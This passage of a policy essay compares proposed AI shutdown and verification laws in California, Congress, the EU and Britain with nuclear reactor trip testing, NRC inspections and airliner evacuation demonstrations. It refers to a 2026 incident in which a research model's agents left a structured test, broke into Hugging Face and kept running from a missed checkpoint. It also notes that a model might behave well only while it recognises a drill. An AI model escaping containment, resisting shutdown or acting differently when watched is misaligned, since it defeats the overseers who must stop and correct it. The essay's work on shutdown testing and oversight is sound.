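Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He expected his successor to get the same thing done, but five or six months later (KALW, 2026, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*). Meanwhile, the state was suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. A lawsuit can punish a developer or make it change its practices, but it comes months after the event.

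By 1 December four lawmakers, whom Newsom did not name, had drafted bills based on the November report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). State senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to slow the pace of AI development. Newsom also promised another executive order so that state agencies could begin preparing for laws that had not yet passed.

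The timetable depends on the new legislature, due to be sworn in on 7 December, and on governor-elect Xavier Becerra. A law passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but CalMatters thinks Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call one. Becerra has promised to put "independent verification" and "real shutdown authority" into law. Wiblin's commentary of 4 December, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the speaker of the Assembly considers AI safety rules a top priority and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses. Some version of the November report therefore has a good chance of becoming law in 2027. A real test of shutdown is much less certain to be included, since a bill could easily adopt the phrase "kill switch" and leave the test to later rules.

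### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal shutdown bill on 23 July 2026. It would require the most powerful developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face is likely to have known of the attack, so the bill probably did not originate as a response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

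The bill would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system, earn at least $500 million a year from it and developed it with more than $100 million worth of computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days to write a rule under which these companies must maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stop the model from producing output
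- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The list does not explicitly include halting a training run, and the bill sets no standard for containment. The Secretary would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

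The Secretary may order the company to act after determining that a serious incident has occurred. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the status data its systems record), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must verify this by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

The "or" in that list weakens the check because a review of the developer's own telemetry would be enough, and telemetry covers only the copies that the developer tracks. Suppose the Secretary had ordered OpenAI to shut down its research model in July and the company had confirmed compliance on 23 July. The telemetry might have supported the company's confirmation, even though the remaining checkpoint would still have been running until 29 July.

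The maximum fine is $2 million a day for any breach, including a late incident report, and $20 million a day for any breach of the emergency provisions, including a failure to preserve the weights. News reports gave the same amounts but described them more narrowly, as the fines for lacking a working switch and for defying an order. At the higher maximum, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

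Under a less noticed clause that may matter more than the fines, a trivial violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. In the hypothetical July case, six days of non-compliance could lead to a fine of up to $120 million. If the missing checkpoint counted as a technical defect, OpenAI would pay nothing, because the company shut the checkpoint down when it found it.

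It is reasonable to forgive a defect that a company finds and repairs, because harsh penalties would discourage companies from looking. But the 30-day grace period starts when the company discovers the defect, and the bill does not require companies to test the switch in advance, so a company that never tests finds no defects to repair. Congress could fix this by requiring regular tests and keeping the grace period for defects those tests reveal.

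The bill also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a developer should not have to file a report each time they succeed. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could argue that agents on another company's servers were no longer part of the test. The drafters could resolve this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

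### The FRONTIER Act and evaluators inside companies

A second federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, relies much more on verification bodies. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would license and oversee IVOs. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would have to retain an IVO for ongoing assessment, which could see unredacted records at any time. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold would undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their published safety framework.

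An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. This authority is broader than the list of capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act and would clearly cover an unreleased research model like the one in July. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, or a final order lasting up to 90 days that could be renewed only on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

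The FRONTIER Act requires the IVO to assess whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", but does not specify a shutdown test. The summary defines acceptable levels as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An inspector could hardly apply this standard to a shutdown switch, and a developer could pass with a switch that has never worked if its model's expected benefits are large enough.

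Another bipartisan federal bill would also use licensed IVOs. Their audits would aim to identify critical safety incidents, and each violation would carry a $1 million penalty. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the bill's auditing and data-sharing requirements.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published principles for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators embedded in the companies with "employee-like access". Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

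Embedded evaluators could see things that a visiting auditor would probably miss, such as OpenAI's decision in June to tolerate a suspicious run. But an evaluator with an employee's access might have known no more than OpenAI's own staff, unless assigned to connect reports from different teams. Common Dreams' list does not include a shutdown test. Amodei leads a company the rules would cover, so his support shows that at least one large developer considers this kind of access workable, but it is poor evidence that the access is sufficient. Critics including Congressman Greg Casar want a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, which would require different things of inspectors.

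### Illinois, the European Union and Britain

Illinois has passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer's framework may well describe how it would stop a model, but that description would not show whether the procedure works.

The European Union can investigate further. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. These powers do not require anyone to measure how long a shutdown takes, and withdrawing a model from the market would not by itself stop copies that the developer runs internally. OpenAI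 notified EU authorities of the July attack, but the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise in testing but no powers to go with it, so it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of independent verification, enforceable containment and a power to stop unsafe development. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and suspend services.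 The committee rightly lists containment separately from the power to stop. It can only make recommendations, so the government would still have to introduce a bill.

### Tests and pass marks

The main American measures differ in whether anyone has to test the switch and in what would count as a pass.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Test of the switch | Standard for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
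| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly compliance audit | No stop time or set trial |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No duty to be inspected | Criteria for IVOs due by May 2027 |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendation | Periodic independent tests | Left to future standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Only after an emergency order | Order carried out "as soon as practicable" |
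| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No specific test | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |

A good reason to keep detailed pass marks out of a statute is that models and data centres change quickly, and a regulator can revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law. A ten-minute limit on shutdown enacted in 2026 might by 2028 be dangerously long, or make no sense for a new kind of system. But somebody still has to set the pass marks, and the AI Kill Switch Act puts the steps in the wrong order. It would require the Secretary to issue the binding rule within 90 days and to publish standards for shutting down a system within 180 days, and those standards would be voluntary. Companies would therefore have to comply with the rule for up to three months before learning what the government considered a good shutdown.

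California's plan has the better sequence, in which the state sets the standards, IVOs turn them into procedures, and developers undergo the tests. But some IVOs might write stricter procedures than others. A pass from one IVO would then mean less than a pass from another, and developers who could choose their IVO would have a reason to pick the most lenient. The state could prevent this by writing a common minimum test, to which IVOs could add harder ones.

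### Objections to emergency powers

Critics can fairly object that the triggers for emergency orders are vague. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a loss-of-control scenario includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The Act's examples include behaviour contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context". An assistant that ignored a hospital's instruction about appointment times might qualify, although shutting down the whole model would be excessive. California's phrase "serious risk of loss of human control" is also open to interpretation. This vagueness makes it hard for executives to predict when the state will intervene and to plan for it.

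Bills usually define serious harm with numerical thresholds. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by the prospect of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger is 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but it applies only to harm that has already happened. Such thresholds can miss serious events. According to GovAI, California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, even though hundreds of agents had broken into another company.

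A better answer is to use different triggers for different demands. A broad trigger does little harm if it only requires a report or a preserved log. A shutdown order needs a narrow trigger, and the requirement to use the least restrictive measure helps when officials have misjudged the danger. Routine tests of the switch need no trigger, because an inspector can measure how long a planned shutdown takes without anyone having to decide whether a catastrophe is imminent.

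Separate state rules are a practical problem for developers. A model that serves customers in fifty states runs in a handful of data centres, so a shutdown order from one state could cut off users in all of them. Separate inspections by several states would also take time from the same small group of engineers. The FRONTIER Act would address this by barring states from imposing new duties of their own on frontier transparency, independent verification and incident reporting.

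The list of barred subjects, as summarised, does not mention emergency shutdown, so California might keep the power to order a stop but lose the power to require an IVO that could check whether the stop would work. The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal bodies from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through Commerce Department orders, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give an overlapping power to Homeland Security. If Congress passed both as drafted, a developer might have good reason to ask a court, during an emergency, which department it had to obey.

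Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, the states have a political opening and even a moral duty to protect their citizens. Congress may not act soon, even though the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects a presidential veto to be very hard to overcome, but sees some signs that kill switches could attract a supermajority. He considers a court challenge a bigger danger to California's rules than an override by Congress. Differences between state laws could do fairly little harm in the case of shutdown tests. The time a company takes to stop its agents is the same in California and Illinois, so one state could accept a test that another had supervised.

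The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the power to shut down a model. Officials might use it to punish a company that had criticised them or to help a competitor, or refuse to use it against a company they favoured. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports, citing two former officials, that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research.

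The proposals protect against misuse to very different degrees. Under the FRONTIER Act, orders expire, Congress receives every order, and the Secretary must justify an order at an expedited hearing if the developer asks for one. California would allow immediate court review and require an investigation afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker protections. Its orders have no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and a request left unanswered for five days counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill requires a report to Congress, but it exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an order had been justified.

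These objections apply much less to inspection than to emergency orders. An official who can order a shutdown can do serious damage by abusing that power, but an inspector who can only watch a drill and report how long the shutdown took cannot interrupt anyone's service. Legislators who distrust the emergency power could reject it and still require the drill. They could also assign inspections and emergency orders to different bodies, so that the inspectors have no stake in whether a shutdown is ever ordered.

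## Nuclear power plants: trip tests, resident inspectors and graded exercises

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had half a century to work on questions that the AI bills leave open, such as who should watch a shutdown test, how often, and what counts as a pass. Its oversight process covers 95 commercial reactors, and 90 of them reached the highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC checks the mechanism that stops a reactor, keeps inspectors at every plant, grades emergency exercises and has staged mock attacks on the plants' guards. In 2026 it cut much of this work back, so its arguments for inspecting less are on record too. (International nuclear safeguards, which look for diverted bomb material, are a separate system.)

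### How a reactor stops

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting uranium atom split others. Control rods absorb neutrons. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common American type, electromagnetic drives hold the rods above the core while the reactor runs. If the current to the drives fails, the rods drop into the core within two or three seconds and the chain reaction ends. Engineers call this a trip, or scram.

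The current passes through two circuit breakers in a row, so opening either one drops the rods. Several sensors measure each important quantity, such as pressure or water level, and the protection system trips the reactor when enough of the readings, often two out of four, pass a set limit. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

Each breaker has two devices that can open it. The undervoltage device opens the breaker when a steady voltage disappears, so a power failure also stops the reactor. The shunt device instead needs a pulse of current to open the breaker.

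Plant staff test these parts separately and at different intervals. Typically they compare sensor readings every shift, test the breakers every month or two, and recalibrate the sensors about every 18 months, when the plant refuels. After refuelling, they also time how long the rods take to fall. While technicians test one of the main breakers, a bypass breaker carries the current to keep the power on. The schedule is a condition of the plant's licence. NRC inspectors watch a sample of the tests and read the results of other tests.

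An AI developer could copy this arrangement by revoking a test agent's credentials every week, ending a small group of running copies every month, and shutting down a whole model only rarely, because that test disrupts service for customers.

The emergency continues after a trip because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with around 6% of the reactor's full power, and pumps have to carry that heat away. Operators therefore train for the hours after a trip as well as for the trip itself. A developer's staff would similarly have to deal with the payments and delegated tasks that a stopped agent leaves behind.

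### Salem, February 1983

On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a signal to trip the reactor, but the breakers failed to open. According to the NRC, an operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same time. The rods fell and the reactor stopped, so the staff assumed the automatic system had worked and restarted the plant.

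Three days later, during another start-up, the system sent another trip signal and both breakers stayed shut. This time about 30 seconds passed before an operator tripped the reactor by hand, which made the failure obvious. According to the NRC's report on restarting the plant, nobody understood until then what had happened on 22 February, so Salem had relied for three days on an automatic trip that did not work.

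The undervoltage devices had stuck, partly because of poor maintenance. The manual trip worked because the operator's switch also sent current to the shunt devices, which were not connected to the automatic signal. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. The NRC notes that in a worse case, a failure to trip could rupture the cooling system or distort the emergency cooling valves, and the core could melt.

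The NRC's response went to every reactor operator in the country. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) gave operators of running reactors 120 days to report, under oath, how far they already complied with a list of demands. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor should trip and doesn't.) The main demands were these:

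- Before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, the plant must understand its cause and how the safety equipment responded.
- Staff must test safety equipment after maintenance work on it.
- Plants must maintain the trip breakers regularly and test the trip system while the reactor runs.
- In pressurised water reactors that use trip breakers, the automatic signal must also operate the shunt device.

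According to the NRC, problems soon followed with a different breaker model at the McGuire plant and another model at San Onofre, so inspectors' concerns extended beyond one plant's maintenance. Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find three breaches.

The danger was already known in 1983. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a critic's history, recounts that the regulator had raised doubts about trip systems in the mid-1960s and that the industry resisted. The two sides exchanged studies through the 1970s. Trip systems then failed three times in June 1980 and twice at Salem, and the regulator adopted a rule in June 1984. The failures led the regulator to act faster than a decade of studies had. The Union considers even that rule too late, because other measures had by then reduced the hazard.

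Some of the new requirements later proved unnecessary, and NRC's *Supplement 1 to Generic Letter 83-28* (1992) withdrew the ones for testing how long breakers last and replacing them periodically. A regulator writing the first shutdown tests for AI could also start with more tests than it needs and later drop those that provide no useful information.

### Reading the record after every stop

The reactor at Salem did stop on 22 February, and this hid the broken mechanism. To find such a fault, an engineer has to check which part stopped the reactor, and this requires records precise enough to separate two events that happen almost together. The NRC's letter therefore covered the plants' event recorders as well as their breakers.

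Nobody has explained why many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once on 12 July. If a developer's control stopped them, the control worked and should be tested regularly. If a job reached its time limit, the developer was lucky and should not rely on that happening again.

The post-trip rule would have applied even more directly a week earlier, after the shared software service failed. Under a rule like the NRC's, OpenAI could not have resumed the tests on 7 July until it had explained how someone had taken administrator control of the service. The explanation might have delayed the tests by weeks, which is a drawback of the rule, but the attack on Hugging Face began four days after the restart.

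AI developers stop jobs throughout the day for ordinary reasons, so an inspector could not demand a review of every stop. A workable rule might cover any stop that follows a safety alarm or whose cause staff can't identify. Such reviews cost less than drills because they examine stops that have already happened.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, with offices on the site. NRC rules give them the same access as regular employees, subject to the same identity, security and radiation checks. The company may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. A resident can therefore walk into the control room during the night shift and see how it works, without arranging a visit first.

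Resident inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. An inspector who works beside the same people for a decade may begin to accept the plant's habits and excuses, or hesitate to write a report that hurts a friend. Banking regulators also keep resident examiners and face the same problem. The plants pay fees to the NRC, which pays the inspectors.

NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper, contains some evidence of how useful resident inspectors are. The NRC grades its findings by colour, from Green (very low safety significance) through White and Yellow to Red. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure that checks whether plants detect and correct their own problems. Twelve were White, and a special team that visited every two years found none of them. The staff concluded that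 resident and regional inspectors were more likely to catch serious problems in their daily work, and proposed abolishing the team visits.

Commissioner Bradley Crowell disagreed. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he argued that the team's purpose was to judge whether the company's whole system for correcting problems worked, and that the team was valuable partly because its members were not assigned to the plant. The Commission kept the team, with two fewer members and a visit every three years. This compromise seems sensible because resident inspectors see what happens day to day, but visitors are more likely to notice things the residents have got used to.

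An NRC employee told CNN, in a report carried by KQ2, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." The planned cuts threatened the employee's job, but the claim fits the staff's figures.

Resident inspectors are hard to retain, however. The NRC reported that seven of its resident offices fell below 90% of their planned staffing in 2025, which was an improvement on previous years. Few people can read an AI developer's logs as easily as its own engineers can, and developers can outbid a public agency for nearly all of them.

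### Emergency exercises and their grades

Each plant holds a full emergency exercise every two years. The company writes the scenario and submits it to the NRC in advance, but the staff taking part do not see it. The scenarios have to vary over an eight-year cycle, so that staff can't rehearse one familiar accident, and they include an armed attack.

During the exercise, the company's evaluators and NRC inspectors both take notes. The company then critiques its own performance, and the inspectors compare that critique with what they saw. A mistake that the company catches and corrects has little consequence for it, but one that its evaluators miss can become an NRC finding. This gives the company a reason to critique itself strictly. It also lets a small inspection team cover a large exercise, because the inspectors grade the critique rather than every action.

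The NRC also keeps a running score, the drill and exercise performance indicator. It counts three kinds of task: classifying the emergency, notifying state and local authorities, and recommending measures to protect the public, such as evacuation. Staff generally have 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the signs are available, and 15 more to notify the authorities. The score is the share of these tasks that staff performed accurately and on time over the previous eight quarters:

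performance = (timely and accurate actions ÷ opportunities) × 100%

A score of at least 90% is Green, a score from 70% to just under 90% is White, and a score below 70% is Yellow. A plant whose staff got 220 of 250 opportunities right over two years would score 88%, which is White, and can expect extra attention from the NRC.

The indicator measures judgement and communication under time pressure and doesn't test valves or breakers. For AI systems, it corresponds to the decision part of stop time, where OpenAI's staff went wrong in June. An equivalent score for a developer might be the share of staged alerts that the on-call engineer recognised and acted on within 30 minutes, OpenAI's own target.

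The score can't help the NRC decide which plant to inspect next, because every plant passed from 2015 to 2024. According to the staff paper, every indicator that left the Green band in those years concerned disturbances in a reactor's operation, which means no plant fell below 90% on its exercises. American plants may be very good at this, but companies run most of the drills that count towards the score and decide how hard to make them. An AI inspector who wanted an informative score would have to set some of the staged alerts personally and make them difficult enough that good teams sometimes fail.

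### Mock attacks and who supplies the attackers

The NRC has tested plants' guards since 1991 in force-on-force exercises. A team of mock attackers, carrying weapons that fire laser pulses, tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the guards try to stop it. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC held the exercises at each plant every eight years until the attacks of 11 September 2001, and every three years afterwards.

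Congress wrote the three-year interval into law in 2005. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) quotes the provision, which requires the NRC to simulate realistic threats as far as practicable and to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest" that could influence the results.

Such a conflict had arisen the year before. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had hired the security company Wackenhut to provide the mock attackers, and Wackenhut also supplied the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear plants. At those plants, the attackers would be testing guards from their own company, and every successful attack would embarrass their employer in front of a customer. The NRC replied that its own staff controlled and judged the exercises, but it is hard for a judge to detect an attacker who holds back slightly.

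The Energy Department's inspector general had already reported in January 2004 that Wackenhut guards at a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had seen the attack scenarios before a 2003 test, which made their good result worthless.

The same conflict could easily arise in AI. A security company that sells a developer software for stopping agents should not also stage the escape that tests the software. An IVO also should not lend staff to run the developer's defences during a drill the IVO is grading.

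The exercises have also proved hard to grade. Until 2026 the NRC labelled each one effective, ineffective or indeterminate. An ineffective result counted as a failure of the plant's defences, yet it produced only a Green finding, the least serious kind. NRC staff argued that time-outs and simulated effects could skew the result, and that the labels had led to a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that both sides learn more if nobody scores the exercise.

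He has a point, because guards who fear a bad label will argue for an easy scenario. But the new approach also removes a verdict that outsiders could use. The NRC says it must send Congress a classified and an unclassified report on its security inspections every year, and neither will now contain a formal verdict on whether the guards stopped the attackers. The NRC could have spared the plants the publicity by keeping the verdict only in the classified version.

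The NRC is handing control of the exercises to the companies. For now, the NRC chooses the targets and the routes of attack, and a plant may write the rest of the scenario, subject to the NRC's approval. The staff wanted two exercises per inspection, since a single one can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission's decision of 2 April, kept the number at one. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe an exercise that the company runs. The Commission also told staff to prepare for the NRC to stop providing the attackers and their laser equipment.

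Groom defends the move by saying that plant staff know their buildings better than the NRC does and will make the scenarios more realistic, and that the NRC will still pick the target. A safety advocate quoted by Oil & Gas 360 called the move a failure of the government's responsibility to protect Americans. NRC staff had warned that giving companies a larger role in designing their own tests might raise concerns about independence. Under the 2005 law, the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations, and a court may have to decide whether watching a company's exercise meets that requirement.

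The NRC will face the problem of 2004 again after 2028, whoever provides the attackers, unless it bars companies from testing their own guards. The industry is also drafting the method for scoring how hard a scenario may be, and the NRC will review it before using it. A cap on difficulty can be fair, because private guards cannot be expected to defeat an army, but it will probably be low if the guards' employers set it.

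### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order signed by President Trump in May 2025 pushed the NRC to reduce the burden of its oversight. In July 2025 its inspectors began examining the minimum number of items each procedure allows, instead of aiming for the average. In early 2026 the staff proposed much larger changes. The table gives the yearly hours of direct inspection at a typical two-reactor site.

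| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem correction, indicators and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total falls by 38%. The staff cut emergency preparedness most, by 56%, and inspectors will evaluate drills every two years instead of every year. The two residents stay and take over some work from visiting specialists. Inspectors will do some of the remaining work remotely, where documents and interviews are enough, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

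The Commission approved most of the staff's proposals on 25 March but cut engineering inspections further. These inspections, in which specialists look for hidden design faults, had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff proposed 175 hours every year. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) ordered the 175-hour inspection only once every three years, or about 58 hours a year on average. Crowell had called an annual engineering inspection essential and asked for a review of the new programme before any further reduction. The NRC also suspended its planned review of the old programme, which had begun only in 2023, so it will not learn how well the old programme worked.

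Two other changes affect what the public sees and what companies have reason to report. Public reports now generally include an inspector's finding only if it had an actual effect on safety, though companies must still correct lesser violations. Since a January 2026 decision (*Staff Requirements*, 2026), the NRC no longer counts White findings towards a plant's rating if the plant identified them itself, although inspectors still follow them up.

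The January change is a good model for AI, because a developer that loses nothing by reporting a fault is more likely to look for one. But raising the threshold for findings would be a mistake in AI. The improvised message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May had done no damage when they saw it, so it would probably have counted as minor.

The staff defend the cuts by arguing that better-run plants need less inspection, and they cite 25 years of records. Events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Trips have averaged about half as many since 2020 as in the programme's first five years. Findings more serious than Green have been about 70% lower since 2015 than before.

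The records cannot show how much of the improvement came from the inspections themselves, and the staff concede that they cannot calculate exactly how many hours are needed. Among the drawbacks they list are that inspectors may miss hidden faults and may discover early signs of decline later. Crowell adds that the staff's comparison omits the peak in inspection hours, which was about 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012. The proposed total is a cut of almost half from that peak. He also recalls a lesson of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, before which the NRC had been so busy licensing new plants that it neglected those already running.

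The NRC will have fewer experienced people to notice if the cuts go too far. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high departures and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that a rule published in November narrows the work of the agency's committee of outside safety advisers, and that the notice places force-on-force exercises and off-site emergency planning outside the committee's reviews. The NRC plans to assess the effects of its inspection changes by December 2028.

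The inspection hours that the NRC required in 2000, about 2,165 per site, are a better starting point for an AI inspectorate than the 2026 figure of 1,245. The reduction was based on nuclear plants' long record of measured performance, which no AI developer has. Even 1,245 hours is more than eight times what the METR and Redwood investigators spent at OpenAI, assuming that their 18 person-days were eight hours each.

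### What a reactor cannot do

A trip breaker may stick or wear out, but it won't behave differently because it is being tested. An AI model might recognise a drill and behave well only until it was over. A containment test can also go out of date with the next model, whereas a monthly breaker test is still good evidence a month later.

Engineers can also calculate how many neutrons the rods will absorb and how fast the reaction will die away, and decades of experiments confirm these calculations. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a group of agents will do in the ten minutes before they stop them. A reactor also has one core in one building, with a fixed number of rods, whereas copies of a model can be stored at several sites. OpenAI found a checkpoint of its research model ten days after the first stop.

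These differences matter less for some tests than for others. A fixed schedule like the one for trip breakers would suit tests of whether a cloud provider ends every copy of a model on its machines when told to, since that depends largely on machinery and contracts. The NRC's exercises already measure human performance, such as whether on-call staff recognise an alarm.

Testing containment is more like the mock attacks, in which the guards face people who plan, improvise and exploit mistakes. The NRC has had more trouble with realism, grading and conflicts of interest in these exercises than in any other part of nuclear inspection, and it is now handing them over to the companies.

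## Aircraft and rockets: timed evacuations, flight termination and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates both airliners and commercial rocket launches in the United States. It has let manufacturers do much of its checking for more than 50 years, while the NRC is only now handing its security exercises to the companies it oversees. The FAA's rules also include a safety test with a time limit measured in seconds, and a way to stop a rocket that works independently of the rocket's own controls.

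### Ninety seconds to empty an airliner

The manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats must show that everyone on a full aircraft can reach the ground within 90 seconds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires an actual demonstration, unless the FAA finds that analysis combined with testing would provide equivalent data.

The FAA first required timed evacuation demonstrations in 1965, according to its *AC 25.803-1A* (2012). Airlines had two minutes and could use only half the exits, because fire or structural damage might block the others in a real accident, as the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* explains. In 1967 the FAA extended the requirement to manufacturers, cut the limit to 90 seconds and required escape slides that deploy automatically. A regulator setting the first time limit for stopping AI agents could likewise start with one that developers can meet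 and tighten it as their tools improve.

Several conditions keep a company from passing the demonstration by rehearsing it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 25*, nobody on board may know beforehand which exits will open. The company may not practise the demonstration with the participants or describe it to them, and nobody who has been in one in the previous six months may take part. Blankets, pillows and carry-on bags lie in the aisles. The cabin has only its emergency lighting, and the crew must stay seated until the starting signal.

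Airbus carried out the best-known of these tests with its double-deck A380 in Hamburg on 26 March 2006. *A380 successful evacuation trial* (2006) reports that 853 passengers and 20 crew left the aircraft in 78 seconds, in complete darkness and through eight of its 16 exits. The authorities had chosen which eight exits to use. *'Over in a Flash'* (Rosenkrans, 2007) puts the rate at about 11 passengers a second, which works out to one person through each open door about every 0.7 seconds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the cabin crew came from a pool of 42 Lufthansa employees picked to represent an average crew in age, training and experience.

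Airbus' *Emergency Evacuation Test* (2023) notes that the number of people in the test becomes the legal limit for the aircraft. According to AviationPros, Airbus had said that evacuating 650 people would have been enough, but by testing with 853 it won approval for much denser cabins than its customers then planned.

### Gym members and other doubts about the test

The volunteers in Hamburg were not typical passengers. Half were Airbus employees and half were members of local gyms, according to the journalist Kieran Daly, who took part. The Airbus employees had a reason to want the test to succeed. The rules required 35% of the participants to be over 50 and at least 40% to be women, but a gym member of 55 is probably fitter than most passengers of that age. Real flights also carry small children, people who cannot walk unaided and people who refuse to leave their bags behind. Daly still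 called the trial successful and had little doubt that a more typical load of 450 to 550 passengers could easily get out in time.

Regulators usually reply that the demonstration is meant to compare aircraft under the same conditions, not to predict how long a real evacuation will take. The risk of injury is another reason to choose fit volunteers, since frail ones would fare worse. In Hamburg, one man broke his leg and 32 other people had minor injuries. An Airbus spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *32 Hurt in Airbus Test Evacuation* called this "in line with what to expect".

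The reply is partly reasonable, because a common test does show whether one cabin layout empties faster than another. But passengers may well think 90 seconds is how long they would need themselves, and for an ordinary load of holidaymakers it is better read as a minimum. A single run also does not show how often the same crew would succeed.

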